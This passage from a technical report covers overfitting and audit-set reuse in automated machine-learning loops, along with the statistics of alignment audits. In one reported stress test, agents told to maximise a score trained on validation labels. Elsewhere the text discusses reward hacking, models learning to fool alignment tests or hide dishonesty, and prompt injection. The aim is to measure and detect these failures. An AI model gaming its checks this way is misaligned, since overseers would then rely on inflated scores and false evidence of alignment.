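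| ImageNet | Classify images | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |

Reproducers matched 38 of 41 records, and the longer descriptions gave the same total. One strategy for predicting text differed from the defaults in about 30 choices. Reproducers kept its full performance with a description of only 16 tokens but did much worse with one of 8 tokens, which no longer included the batch size and two details of the architecture.

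The 5% criterion is generous. Reproducers with a blank description reached 79.2% on Folktables and 91.1% on SST-2, while explorers in a later experiment finished at 81.9% and 94.3%. These relative differences are below 5%, so a reproducer that had learned nothing from its description would probably have passed on both datasets, which makes the eight matches there weak evidence. The evidence is stronger on Gene-Expr, where reproducers with a blank description reached 61.8% and explorers reached about 75%.

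The mathematical guarantee is also weak. A description of *B* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V* allows at most *V*^(*B*+1) different messages, so the counting argument used for reversion gives a limit of

√(((*B* + 1) · ln *V* + ln(2/δ))/(2*n*)).

For a 32-token description, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 examples, the limit is about 20 percentage points. It applies only to the reproducer's model. Bertran and colleagues consider it loose because real descriptions use a small part of the vocabulary.

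The holdout scores are more direct evidence. They stayed close to the explorers' validation scores throughout, on all eight datasets, even though the explorers received exact scores at every step.

### One bit per reading

In a second experiment, explorers learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. Unlike the feedback from Blum and Hardt's Ladder, this feedback included no scores. Over three runs per dataset, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat explorers with exact scores on the holdout for all eight datasets. The useful differences between strategies were apparently large enough that explorers didn't need to know their exact size.

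The earlier count of possible histories also gives a limit for every record along the way. With *T* readings, the *j*-th record can arise from at most

*N*ⱼ = (*T* − 1 choose *j* − 1)

different histories. If the researchers allow up to *J* records and divide the error probability δ equally among them, the limit for record *j* is

εⱼ = √(ln(2 · *J* · *N*ⱼ/δ)/(2*n*)).

With 5,000 examples, 50 readings, at most 7 records and 95% confidence, this gives:

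| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 1 | 49 | 1,176 | 18,424 | 211,876 | 1.9 million | 14 million |
| Limit, in points | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

The limits hold for all seven records at once, provided that the researchers fix the number of readings and records beforehand.

Bertran and colleagues narrow the limits for accurate classifiers by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with one that takes accuracy into account. For the last CIFAR-10 model, which scored 93.9% on the validation set, the interval shrinks from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. On the five classification datasets, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, always within the limits.

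In these experiments, one-bit feedback let developers prove a model had improved without using up a second dataset, and it didn't measurably harm the search. The experiments don't show that it prevented overfitting, because there was almost none to prevent.

### Agents that train on the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the same kind of agent overfit. They let explorers open the validation examples and their labels, and told them that their sole objective was to maximise the validation score. For some datasets they also made memorisation more rewarding. They cut the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and randomly corrupted 10% of both the validation and training labels. For ImageNet they used 500 images from 100 classes.

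The agents soon began training on the validation examples. Some mixed them into the training data, some fine-tuned a finished model on them, and some switched to training on nothing else. For 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in relative terms.

Reproducers couldn't copy these gains from a description of 128 tokens. "Train on the validation set" is a short instruction, but it's useless to an agent that doesn't have the validation set. The researchers flagged a record when the reproducer's validation result fell more than 5% short of the explorer's:

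| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfit by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfit by that much | 6 | 58 |

This check is promising but would be less reliable in a loop where overfitting is rare. If 1 in 20 records were overfit and the error rates stayed the same, only about 36% of the flags would be correct. The thresholds also let an overfit of a few points go unnoticed, and each check requires another training run.

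Short exploits, such as the instruction in Yin and colleagues' experiments to answer "A" without reasoning, would probably pass this check. A reproducer could follow that instruction perfectly and get the same inflated score on the same questions. The check detects gains that depend on having the examples, but not gains that come from a biased set of questions or a faulty scorer.

The stress test changed the agents' access and instructions together, and sometimes the data too, so it can't separate their effects. Agents also trained on the validation data in three tasks where only the access and instructions had changed, so small validation sets and wrong labels weren't necessary for this behavior. Nobody tested the aggressive instructions without access, or access with neutral instructions.

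### Overtuning in hyperparameter search

Reuse can also cause harm when developers have no access to the examples and only run an ordinary hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree, that developers choose by training many versions and comparing their validation scores. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measured how often this search replaces a good configuration with a worse one that got a better validation score.

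Their measure considers every configuration that held the validation record at some point in a run. Relative overtuning is

(*E*_final − *E*_best)/(*E*_first − *E*_best),

where *E*_final is the test error of the last record-holder, *E*_best the lowest test error of any record-holder and *E*_first the test error of the first configuration. Suppose the error starts at 20%, falls to 15% and ends at 16%. The relative overtuning is 0.2, meaning that the search lost a fifth of its gain. If it ends at 21%, the value is 1.2, and the developer would have done better not to tune at all. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe. A perfect final audit of the record-holders would recover the whole loss.

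They applied this measure to published data from seven large studies. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which no record-holder had improved the test score by at least 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points for accuracy. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning, 70% (including those) lost less than a tenth of the gain, and 10% had severe overtuning. The rates varied widely. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

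The 10% figure could be too low, because some of the excluded runs had no gain to find, and changing the chosen configuration in those runs could only do harm. It could also be too high, because test scores are noisy. If two similar models disagree on 5% of 5,000 test examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.3 points, three times the smallest gain that Schneider and colleagues counted. Some apparently severe cases may therefore be tiny losses divided by tiny gains, and they acknowledge that the measure can exaggerate in this way.

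A closer analysis of 14,400 runs used a fitted model to estimate what made overtuning more likely. Each run tried 500 random configurations on a dataset of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. The odds of any overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500, and about 40% lower with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation split. CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, had five times the odds of a simple linear model. The odds roughly doubled over the first half of a run and then barely changed, much as selection bias grows quickly over the first few readings and slowly afterwards.

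These searches were random, so no configuration depended on earlier scores, and the overtuning came from selecting among noisy scores. Schneider and colleagues also examined two methods that use earlier scores to choose the next configuration. Overtuning was slightly more common with these methods, but about a quarter smaller when it occurred. Hambardzumyan and colleagues similarly traced the decline of their competition agents to noisy scoring rather than to memorisation.

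Setting aside an audit set doesn't always help when the dataset is small. Schneider and colleagues cite work by Lévesque on 118 datasets, in which reserving separate data for the final selection made the chosen models worse because less data remained for the search. Repeated cross-validation uses the same examples for the search and the final selection, and may be the better choice when there are only a few hundred examples.

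### Conditions that make reuse harmful

The size of an audit set matters mainly in relation to the improvements that developers hope to detect. In the cases where reuse did little harm, the real gains were many times larger than the noise in one reading:

| Improvement | Examples read | Standard error of one reading | Approximate real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from AlexNet to the best model | 50,000 | 0.2 points | 28 points |
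| Gene-Expr, from first to last record | 20,000 | 0.3 points | 18 points |
| SST-2, from first to last record | 20,000 | 0.2 points | 4 points |
| Folktables, from first to last record | 50,000 | 0.2 points | 3.5 points |

In Schneider and colleagues' smallest datasets, a single validation split had 100 examples, which gives a standard error of 4 points at 80% accuracy. Many searches could gain less than a tenth of a point. A loop can move from the safe situation to the harmful one during a single run, because early edits often bring large improvements and later edits bring small ones on the same questions.

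Giving an agent access to the audit examples is more dangerous than giving it any realistic number of readings. Fifty one-bit readings that include seven records can convey about 24 bits. The labels of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images contain about 16,600 bits, and an agent that can open the file gets all of them at once. Developers should therefore first keep audit examples out of the agent's workspace, and then consider rounding scores or limiting readings.

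There is less evidence on pressure to maximise the score. Bertran and colleagues' agents did not cheat when their instructions were neutral and they could not access the examples, but did when both conditions changed. The Higgs team overfit by pursuing the public score without access to the labels, but still finished eighth among nearly 2,000 participants. Feldman and colleagues' attack on ImageNet gained only 3 points from 5,000 readings. Pressure alone probably does limited damage on a large audit set that agents can't open. But many agent loops use only a few dozen questions, and the limited harm from reuse on ImageNet and Kaggle is little reassurance for sets that small.

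## How often to read the audit set and what it costs

An audit of a few dozen questions is quick but too noisy to distinguish similar checkpoints. An audit of several thousand questions can use as much compute as many steps of the search. Developers therefore have to decide how many questions to hold back and how often to run the audit.

Using an audit set takes more than compute. Saved checkpoints need storage, which is trivial for a script but not for model weights. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB, and a file that can resume training is usually several times larger. The audit questions also can't be used for training, like the 20% of labelled data that AIRA2 holds back. With early stopping, the run continues past its best checkpoint until the readings confirm a decline, and the developers discard those extra steps. Finally, readings that influence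 the search make the audit set less reliable. Going from 20 to 40 readings of 1,000 questions raises the worst-case limit for reversion from 9.4 points to 12.5.

Yin and colleagues' stopping rule saved more than 90% of the tokens on one benchmark and needs no extra readings, whereas a separate audit uses additional compute for its readings.

### Balancing readings against overshoot

Frequent readings use more compute but reveal a decline sooner. Let *D* be the number of training steps between readings, and let *a* be the number of steps that use as much compute as one reading. If quality peaks near step *T*, the readings up to the peak use as much compute as *aT*/*D* steps.

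The run stops after *p* consecutive declines. On average, the first reading after the peak comes half an interval late. If it is still higher than the reading before it, the run needs *p* more readings to stop, so the overshoot is about (*p* + ½)*D*. The total cost is

*aT*/*D* + (*p* + ½)*D*.

Its slope is −*aT*/*D*² + (*p* + ½), which is zero at

*D* = √(*aT*/(*p* + ½)).

With *a* = 10, *T* = 1,000 and *p* = 2, the best interval is about 63 steps:

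| Steps between readings | Cost of readings | Overshoot | Total, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| 40 | 250 | 100 | 350 |
| 63 | 159 | 158 | 316 |
| 100 | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| 200 | 50 | 500 | 550 |

The interval doesn't need to be chosen precisely, because one twice or half as long as the best raises the total by only 25%. For the same reason, it matters little that (*p* + ½)*D* slightly overestimates the average overshoot. If quality rises and falls equally fast around the peak, the first reading after the peak is lower than the one before it half the time. The average overshoot is then *pD*, and the best interval is 71 steps.

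Readings during the overshoot add about (*p* + ½)*a* steps whatever the interval, which is 25 steps here. Finding and confirming the peak therefore takes about 340 steps. If the budget would have ended the run at step 1,200, early stopping would use more compute than it saved, and only a better checkpoint could justify it.

The same trade-off arises when a computer cluster saves its work in case of a crash. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation of the standard formula for the time between saves, √(2 · time between failures · time per save). This is the audit rule with *p* = 0, since a crash needs no confirmation. With one failure an hour and one second per save, the cluster should save every 1.4 minutes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) points out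 that waste is lowest when the time spent saving equals the expected time lost. The table shows the same balance at 63 steps.

Saxena and colleagues also recommend keeping more than one save, because the latest may already contain an undetected error. An audited run needs earlier saves too, because when it stops after two declines, its best checkpoint is at least two readings old.

### When nobody knows where the peak is

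The formula needs *T*, which developers can only guess. A guess that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, so it adds 25% to the cost. A better approach is to let the interval change during the run. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, a paper from operations research, minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from a failure that nobody has noticed. Applied to the costs here, its approach gives

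*D* = √(*a*/((*p* + ½)*h*)),

where *h* is the chance that the peak comes at the next step, if it hasn't come already. When *h* is always 1 in 1,000, the interval is again 63 steps. If early peaks are likely, with *h* at 1 in 50 near the start, readings there should be 14 steps apart. The legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell between steps 15 and 45 would have needed a schedule like that.

The best schedule is very different if every check is equally likely to stop a run, however long the interval before it. Chen, Saied and colleagues (2022) made this assumption in *ACE*, where they studied searches over training settings in which each model also had to meet a requirement, such as fairness, that took a lot of compute to check. The best schedule is then always to check either after every step or only at the end. For a run of up to 16 steps and a stopping probability of one half, checking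 after every step takes less compute overall if one check takes less compute than 14 steps.

This suits a search that discards a fixed share of the weakest runs at each check, but not a single run with a peak, because reading the audit set twice as often doesn't make the peak come sooner. Audits could still borrow one part of their method, which is to check the requirement only when the ordinary score beats the best that any acceptable model has achieved. An audit could similarly skip checkpoints with poor search scores, though it would then miss good checkpoints whose search scores are misleadingly low.

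### What the interval rule leaves out

The rule assumes that every reading is exact. Suppose accuracy is rising by 10 points per 1,000 steps, and neighbouring checkpoints differ on 5% of 1,000 audit questions. With readings every 63 steps, the real gain between readings is 0.6 points and the standard error of the difference is 0.7, so almost one reading in five shows a false decline. With readings every 200 steps, the gain is 2 points and only about one reading in 400 shows a false decline. Once quality levels off, three readings with independent errors fall in descending order one time in six, which is enough to stop a run with *p* = 2. Noise therefore favours a longer interval or more patience. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* treats the harder problem of scheduling checks that can be wrong.

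A peak can also fall between two readings, but this is a serious problem only if the peak is narrow. If quality is 1 point lower at 100 steps from the peak, and the loss grows with the square of the distance, reading every 63 steps loses at most 0.1 points. Reading every 200 steps loses a third of a point on average and 1 point at worst.

If there are several peaks, *T* is only the first that lasts long enough to stop the run, and a better one may follow. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared early stopping with end selection on 26 small tabular datasets and two image benchmarks. They measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best in the full run. With end selection, choosing by the measure that mattered, such as accuracy, often did at least as well as choosing by a validation loss, but the same measures sometimes led to larger shortfalls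 with early stopping. A plausible reason is that accuracy moves in jumps and can go several readings without a new best. Developers could stop on a smoother measure and choose by accuracy afterwards, but no measure was best in every setting.

The rule also does not account for adaptive reuse. In a run with reversion, the interval between readings should therefore be longer than the formula gives, to limit overfitting to the audit set.

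End selection needs no interval rule, because there is no overshoot to limit. If the developers save every checkpoint, they can score every fifth one on the audit set after the run, then score the checkpoints on either side of the best one. The bound on the error must cover all the saved checkpoints, not just the ones they scored.

### How many questions an audit needs

For small differences, the earlier formula for the standard error simplifies to √(*q*/*n*), where *q* is the share of the *n* questions that only one checkpoint gets right. A true difference *d* equals two standard errors when

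*n* = 4*q*/*d*².

For checkpoints that disagree on 10% of questions and differ by 2 points, this is 4 · 0.1/0.02² = 1,000 questions.

Even then, the measured difference reaches two standard errors only about half the time, since it is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest difference that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time as 2.8 · √(*q*/*n*). By that standard, the required number of questions almost doubles:

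| Share of questions with disagreement | True difference | Questions for two standard errors | Questions for 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 500 | 980 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,000 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 2 points | 2,000 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 1 point | 4,000 | 7,850 |

Many published comparisons use too few questions to detect small differences. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has a test set of 322 items on which its top five fine-tuned systems disagree 3.6% of the time on average. Under its stricter 1% test, the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five is 2.8. Comparing unrelated models takes more questions than comparing neighbouring checkpoints, because unrelated models disagree more often. *Music I Care About* (2026), which compares models on questions about music, needed 1,500 questions to detect a 2-point difference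 between every pair of models, and 300 questions could detect only a 6-point difference.

When questions are scarce, developers can have the model answer each one several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example with 198 questions, in which going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Answering 198 questions ten times takes about as much compute as answering 1,980 questions once. By the same formula, the smallest detectable difference with the larger set would be 4.2 points, so new questions are the better use of compute if developers can get them.

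### Many small readings or a few large ones

Each reading of a larger audit set takes more compute, so the best interval between readings is longer. If reading 1,000 questions takes as much compute as 10 training steps, reading 4,000 takes as much as 40, and the best interval in the earlier example doubles to 126 steps.

With a fixed budget, developers have to trade the number of readings against their precision. Suppose they can afford 4,000 answers in total for end selection. The checkpoints' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and any two checkpoints disagree on 10% of questions. The formula used earlier for the real advantage of the selected checkpoint gives:

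| Checkpoints read | Questions per reading | Average advantage over a typical checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.50 points |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.84 points |
| 10 | 400 | 1.03 points |
| 20 | 200 | 1.00 points |
| 40 | 100 | 0.88 points |
| 100 | 40 | 0.68 points |

Testing 100 checkpoints on 40 questions each leads to a worse selection, on average, than testing four on 1,000 each. Testing more checkpoints provides more good ones to choose from, but with only 40 questions each, luck affects the ranking much more than quality does. The best choice here is to test about 10 checkpoints on 400 questions each. This calculation assumes that one checkpoint's quality is unrelated to another's. In a real run, neighbouring checkpoints tend to be equally good, so testing more of them helps even less.

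Averaging neighbouring readings can remove some of the noise without taking new readings. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on one science benchmark spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of language models with a billion parameters. When they used scores from partway through training to predict which of two models would be ahead at the end, a moving average gave better predictions than a single checkpoint at almost every stage. But in an audit, averaging delays the first sign of a decline, and it can't remove errors that come from rereading the same unrepresentative questions.

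A finer measure can help more than a larger audit set. Heineman and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail scores with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. To compare the two measures, they divided the spread of scores between models by the variation between neighbouring checkpoints. On a set of programming problems, this ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. It was also higher on 16 selected topics of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, than on the whole test, so adding questions doesn't always help. *Olmo 3* (2025) used the same ratio to revise its development tests, replacing samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where possible and dropping some noisy benchmarks. A probability score is a proxy, though, and an audit still has to measure what the developers care about.

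### EvalStop's simulated runs

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how the interval between readings affects early stopping when many teams share a cluster. Its program monitors each job's score on held-out evaluations. It ends a job after two consecutive declines, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the GPUs to other jobs.

All the results come from a simulator. In the main experiment, 200 jobs share 64 GPUs, and 80% of the jobs are reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhang and colleagues built 60% of those runs to show reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in its reward. In these runs, the held-out score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training, then falls by 10 to 30 points. In the other 40%, the score keeps rising, with some noise, until the end. The table shows how well different rules identified the runs built to decline, averaged over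 five simulations.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Stop every feedback run at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

Precision is the share of stopped runs that were built to decline, and recall is the share of declining runs that the rule stopped. The false-positive rate must also count other kinds of job, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as the share of healthy feedback runs that the rule stopped. Under that description, a rule that stops every feedback run would score 100%, not 64.5%. Among healthy feedback runs alone, the rate for two declines is still low, at about 2.3%, or one in 43.

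The simulated runs suit this rule unusually well because they have one peak and a large fall, and the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise to 5 points, about the level for a 64-question audit at 80% accuracy, precision fell to 91.3% and recall to 88.9%. At 12 points, precision was 81.1% and recall was 69.6%. Zhang and colleagues did not test the rule on records of real training runs, where a decline might be only 2 points.

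The number of declines required made a large difference:

| Consecutive declines required | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs stopped, out of 200 | 127 | 93 | 57 | 2 | 0 |

A caption in the paper gives 160 jobs for one decline, but the text and the detailed results give 127. Requiring four declines fails because readings are taken every 15% of the run and the peak comes after 55%, which rarely leaves time for four declines before training ends.

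Shortening the interval saved much more compute:

| Interval, as a share of the run | 5% | 10% | 15% (default) | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute saved | 24.1% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.7% |

The 24.1% saving looks too high to come only from stopping runs after their peak. Declining runs peak 65% of the way through on average, so stopping each one at its peak would save 35% of its compute. If declining runs use 60% of the cluster's compute, these stops could save at most 21%, and waiting for two declines lowers that further. With readings this frequent, the rule probably also stopped runs that were still improving. Zhang and colleagues give no precision or false-positive rate for this interval. Even perfect precision wouldn't rule out such early stops, because precision counts any stop of a run built to decline as correct, including a stop before the peak.

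"Compute saved" also leaves out the GPU time spent on readings, because it counts only the training that the stop avoided. In the simulator, a reading takes 1, 3 or 5 minutes, depending on the size of the model. A feedback run lasts 210 minutes on average. Twenty 5-minute readings would add 100 minutes to a full run, compared with 30 minutes for six readings at the default interval. The extra 70 minutes is a third of the training time, which exceeds the 14 additional points of compute saved. With 1-minute readings, the extra time is only 7% of the training time.

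Zhang and colleagues conclude that more frequent readings can save more compute than they use, and the interval rule partly supports this. For an average run, it gives an interval of 3.5% with 1-minute readings and 8% with 5-minute readings, both well below the default. But with 5-minute readings, the readings and the overshoot would together use 39% of the planned run, and only 35% of it remains after the average peak, so early stopping would save no compute. Jobs in the simulator averaged 867 minutes with readings every 5%, instead of 1,018. Stopping healthy runs also shortens the average, though, so this doesn't show that the extra readings were worthwhile.

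### Cheap readings first, full readings later

Another way to limit the number of full readings is to give every candidate a quick test and only the promising ones a full reading. *ArchPilot* (2025), a system of agents that write machine-learning code, trains each candidate for one epoch on 10% of the data and combines several quick scores into one. It fully trains some candidates and uses their results to adjust the weights of the quick scores.

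Testing 20 checkpoints on 200 questions each and then the best four on 1,000 each takes 8,000 answers, compared with 20,000 for testing all of them on 1,000. The shortlist has to be long enough that noise doesn't eliminate the best checkpoint. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of questions, two standard errors of the difference between their scores is 4.5 points on 200 questions. When most of the run lies within 4.5 points of the leader, a cautious shortlist includes nearly every checkpoint and saves almost no answers.

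*Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* (Baskaran, Hebbar et al., ICML 2026) varies the quality of the test during the search. A program outside the agents' control scores every candidate under the same conditions. It starts with tests that need less compute, such as shorter training or less data, and makes them more thorough as the search converges. This suits the usual pattern of improvement, because early gains are often large enough for a rough test to detect and later ones aren't.

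The evidence is one run on one task, predicting air pressure in a medical ventilator. In 12 hours it reached an average error of 0.1354, better than all previous methods. The run doesn't separate the benefit of improving the test from the benefit of scoring every candidate consistently, and consistent scoring made a large difference in AIRA2. Changing the test also makes old and new scores incomparable, so a loop should rescore its best candidate so far whenever the test changes.

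These tests guide the search. Audit readings can also use less compute, but this can introduce errors. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves compute by predicting whether an agent will succeed at a task before it has finished. This shifts measured success rates by 1 to 2 points, so the paper recommends it for comparing versions during development, with full runs for final results. A shift that is the same for every checkpoint doesn't affect comparisons, but the predictor is trained on earlier agents' attempts and may mispredict the results of an agent that has changed a great deal. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes a similar limitation in methods that test on a subset of questions, because developers typically calibrate them on different language models, not on successive versions of one agent.

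### EvoRank's small scoring fold and large audit fold

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) shows how misleading a quick search score can be and how a large audit can reveal this. Its loop used a language model to rewrite programs that rank hotels for an online travel agency. For speed, the loop trained and scored each candidate on a fold, or portion, of 8,000 search queries, with about 1,600 queries for scoring. One evaluation took 5 to 40 seconds. Patel and Patel then rescored the selected programs on about 60,000 queries that the loop had never used. They measured NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the relevant hotels are near the top of the first ten results.

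In the first experiment, the loop could change only the ranking model's training objective. Scores on the small fold rose steadily, but on the 60,000 queries the best program beat its starting point by 0.0002, which is indistinguishable from chance. A random search with the same budget did at least as well. This happened because a single component of the objective usually changed the score by less than 0.005, while the margin of error on the small fold was 0.007 to 0.009.

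Giving the language model expert knowledge or more detailed feedback didn't improve the results on the large fold. Raising the number of scoring queries from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise in the search score and tripled the gain that remained on the large fold. Choosing differently among the final programs could not have recovered improvements that the search loop had failed to detect.

In the second experiment, the loop could change the whole program, including its input features and how it combined models. In each of three runs, about 70% of the gain on the small fold also appeared on the large one. The best program beat a carefully tuned standard method by 0.0057, with a 95% interval of 0.0041 to 0.0073.

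Training on the full dataset showed another limit of small-scale tests. One of the discovered programs scored 0.4490, above the 0.4349 of the standard method with settings tuned on the small fold. When Patel and Patel retuned the standard method on the full data, it scored 0.4544 and beat the program. With comparable settings, the program scored 0.4619 and led again. A large audit set couldn't have prevented the first misleading comparison, because the problem was the small scale of the tuning, not the number of test queries.

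Patel and Patel recommend measuring the noise of the search score and building one promising candidate by hand before starting the search, then going ahead only if the candidate's gain is at least 2.5 times the noise. Their own candidate gained 0.013 and passed. That gain is less than twice the margin of error from the first experiment, so they must have measured the noise differently, perhaps as a standard error, which would be about half as large. A team that copies the threshold should first choose its definition of noise, since the same candidate would pass under one definition and fail under the other.

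## When the audit measures alignment

An audit can also test for behavior that developers want to prevent, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Here, a model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend in real use as well as in tests. Developers can't observe how a model behaves in real use before release, so they have to rely on tests that a misaligned model may pass. They must also decide whether to train the model to pass those tests or keep the tests for the audit.

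### Rejecting models and training them to pass

Suppose that 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model. The developers have a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time for both kinds of model. Out of 100 attempts, they can expect these results:

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9 | 9 |
| Fail | 1 | 81 |

If the developers discard every model that fails, a model that passes has a 9/18, or 50%, chance of being aligned, five times the chance before the test.

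Now suppose they add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. If the test is easy to fool, a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass, while aligning it would take a much larger one. Training will probably find the small change. In the worst case, all 100 models pass although only 10 are aligned, so passing is no longer evidence of alignment. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback, described a milder version of this in lectures in November 2026. He said that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly (Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

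The calculation is easier to adapt in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test · (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned).

In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1:9 before the test. Aligned models are 9 times as likely to pass, so a pass raises the odds to 1:1. With less favourable numbers, a test adds little. If only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, which is about a 2% chance that the model is aligned.

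Several tests can make up for a low starting rate if their errors are independent. Starting from 1%, one test with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability to 8%, two raise it to 45% and three to 88%. If a model can pass all three tests with the same trick, the second and third add no evidence.

### How restarts and reversion change the odds

The 50% figure depends on how the developers respond to a failure. If they throw the model away and start afresh with another idea from the same list, each new model has the same 10% chance of being aligned, and the next one to pass is again aligned with a probability of 50%. Other policies give a misaligned model more chances to pass:

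| Policy | Invented assumption | Chance that a model that passes is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Discard failed runs and start afresh | Each run takes the test once | 50% |
| Return any of a run's five checkpoints that passes | The run is aligned or misaligned throughout, and errors are independent | 21% |
| Return to a misaligned checkpoint and continue | Each attempt has a 1% chance of making it aligned and a 9% chance of making it pass while misaligned | 10% |
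| Train on the test | Every model learns to pass | 10% |

In the second row, a misaligned run has a 41% chance that at least one of its five checkpoints passes by luck, compared with 10% for a single test. In the third row, the loop keeps restoring the checkpoint until something passes, so the share of false successes depends only on how likely the model is to learn to fool the test relative to becoming aligned. If fooling the test is nine times as likely, nine out of ten successes will be false.

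Repeated reversion therefore works like a weak form of training on the test. Each audit gives the search far less information than a penalty in the training objective would, so a few reversions may do little harm, but hundreds could do a lot. The earlier error bound for reversion doesn't cover this risk, because a model that has learned to pass the test without being aligned would also pass it on fresh questions.

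Fresh starts also help less when attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea on the list works, and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the first failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Developers who keep going until something passes will end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as if they had no test. Real attempts probably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, since the same people tend to design all of them with similar methods.

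### When training on the test is better

Holding a test back keeps it informative but doesn't increase the share of aligned models. Training on the test may increase that share, and the formula for the odds shows when the increase outweighs the lost information. If 10% of models are aligned, rejecting those that fail the held-out test raises the share to 50%. Training on the test gives a better result if it raises the share from 10% to 60%, even if it makes the test useless. If training lowers the ratio of pass rates from 9 to 3, it matches the held-out result once 25% of the models are aligned.

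This could happen if a model's values form early in training and are hard to change later. A penalty for dishonesty might then make a model more honest early in training, but later only teach it to hide its dishonesty. A model may also be less able to fool a test early in a run, before it is capable enough to work out what the test is for. Developers who plan to reject models should therefore test some early checkpoints as well as the final one.

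The number of runs that developers can afford also matters. With a pass rate of 18%, they need 5.6 runs on average to get one pass, and there is a 55% chance that three runs all fail. A company that has spent billions on training may then release a model that failed, in which case the held-out test gives no protection.

Developers can also use the test to compare training methods on small models they don't intend to release. Suppose half the ideas on the list never work and the other half produce an aligned model 20% of the time. Models from the useless ideas pass 10% of the time, and models from the useful ones pass 26% of the time. If developers identify the useful ideas and restart with only those, they can raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 69%. Telling the two pass rates apart would take dozens of runs per idea, so this is practical only if the runs are small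 and their results carry over to larger models.

Which policy is better depends on how easily a model can score well on the test without being aligned, and on how much training on the test really improves the model. Developers with several tests can train on some and hold back the others to measure whether the improvement extends to them.

### Automated researchers with a held-out benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used separate search, audit and final tests in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten kinds of misaligned behaviour to reduce in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received its scores on three to five safety benchmarks, which supplied the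 search score. Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, was the audit set. The final test was Petri, a program in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and judges the result.

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. The search score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and 10% on a fourth, the ordinary average is 62.5% but the geometric mean is only 48%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the search score is zero. This makes it harder for a method to get a high search score by exploiting a single test.

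The table shows the best search score for each behaviour, from Chen and colleagues, and what was new in the held-out benchmark.

| Behaviour | Gap closed on the search benchmarks | What the held-out benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
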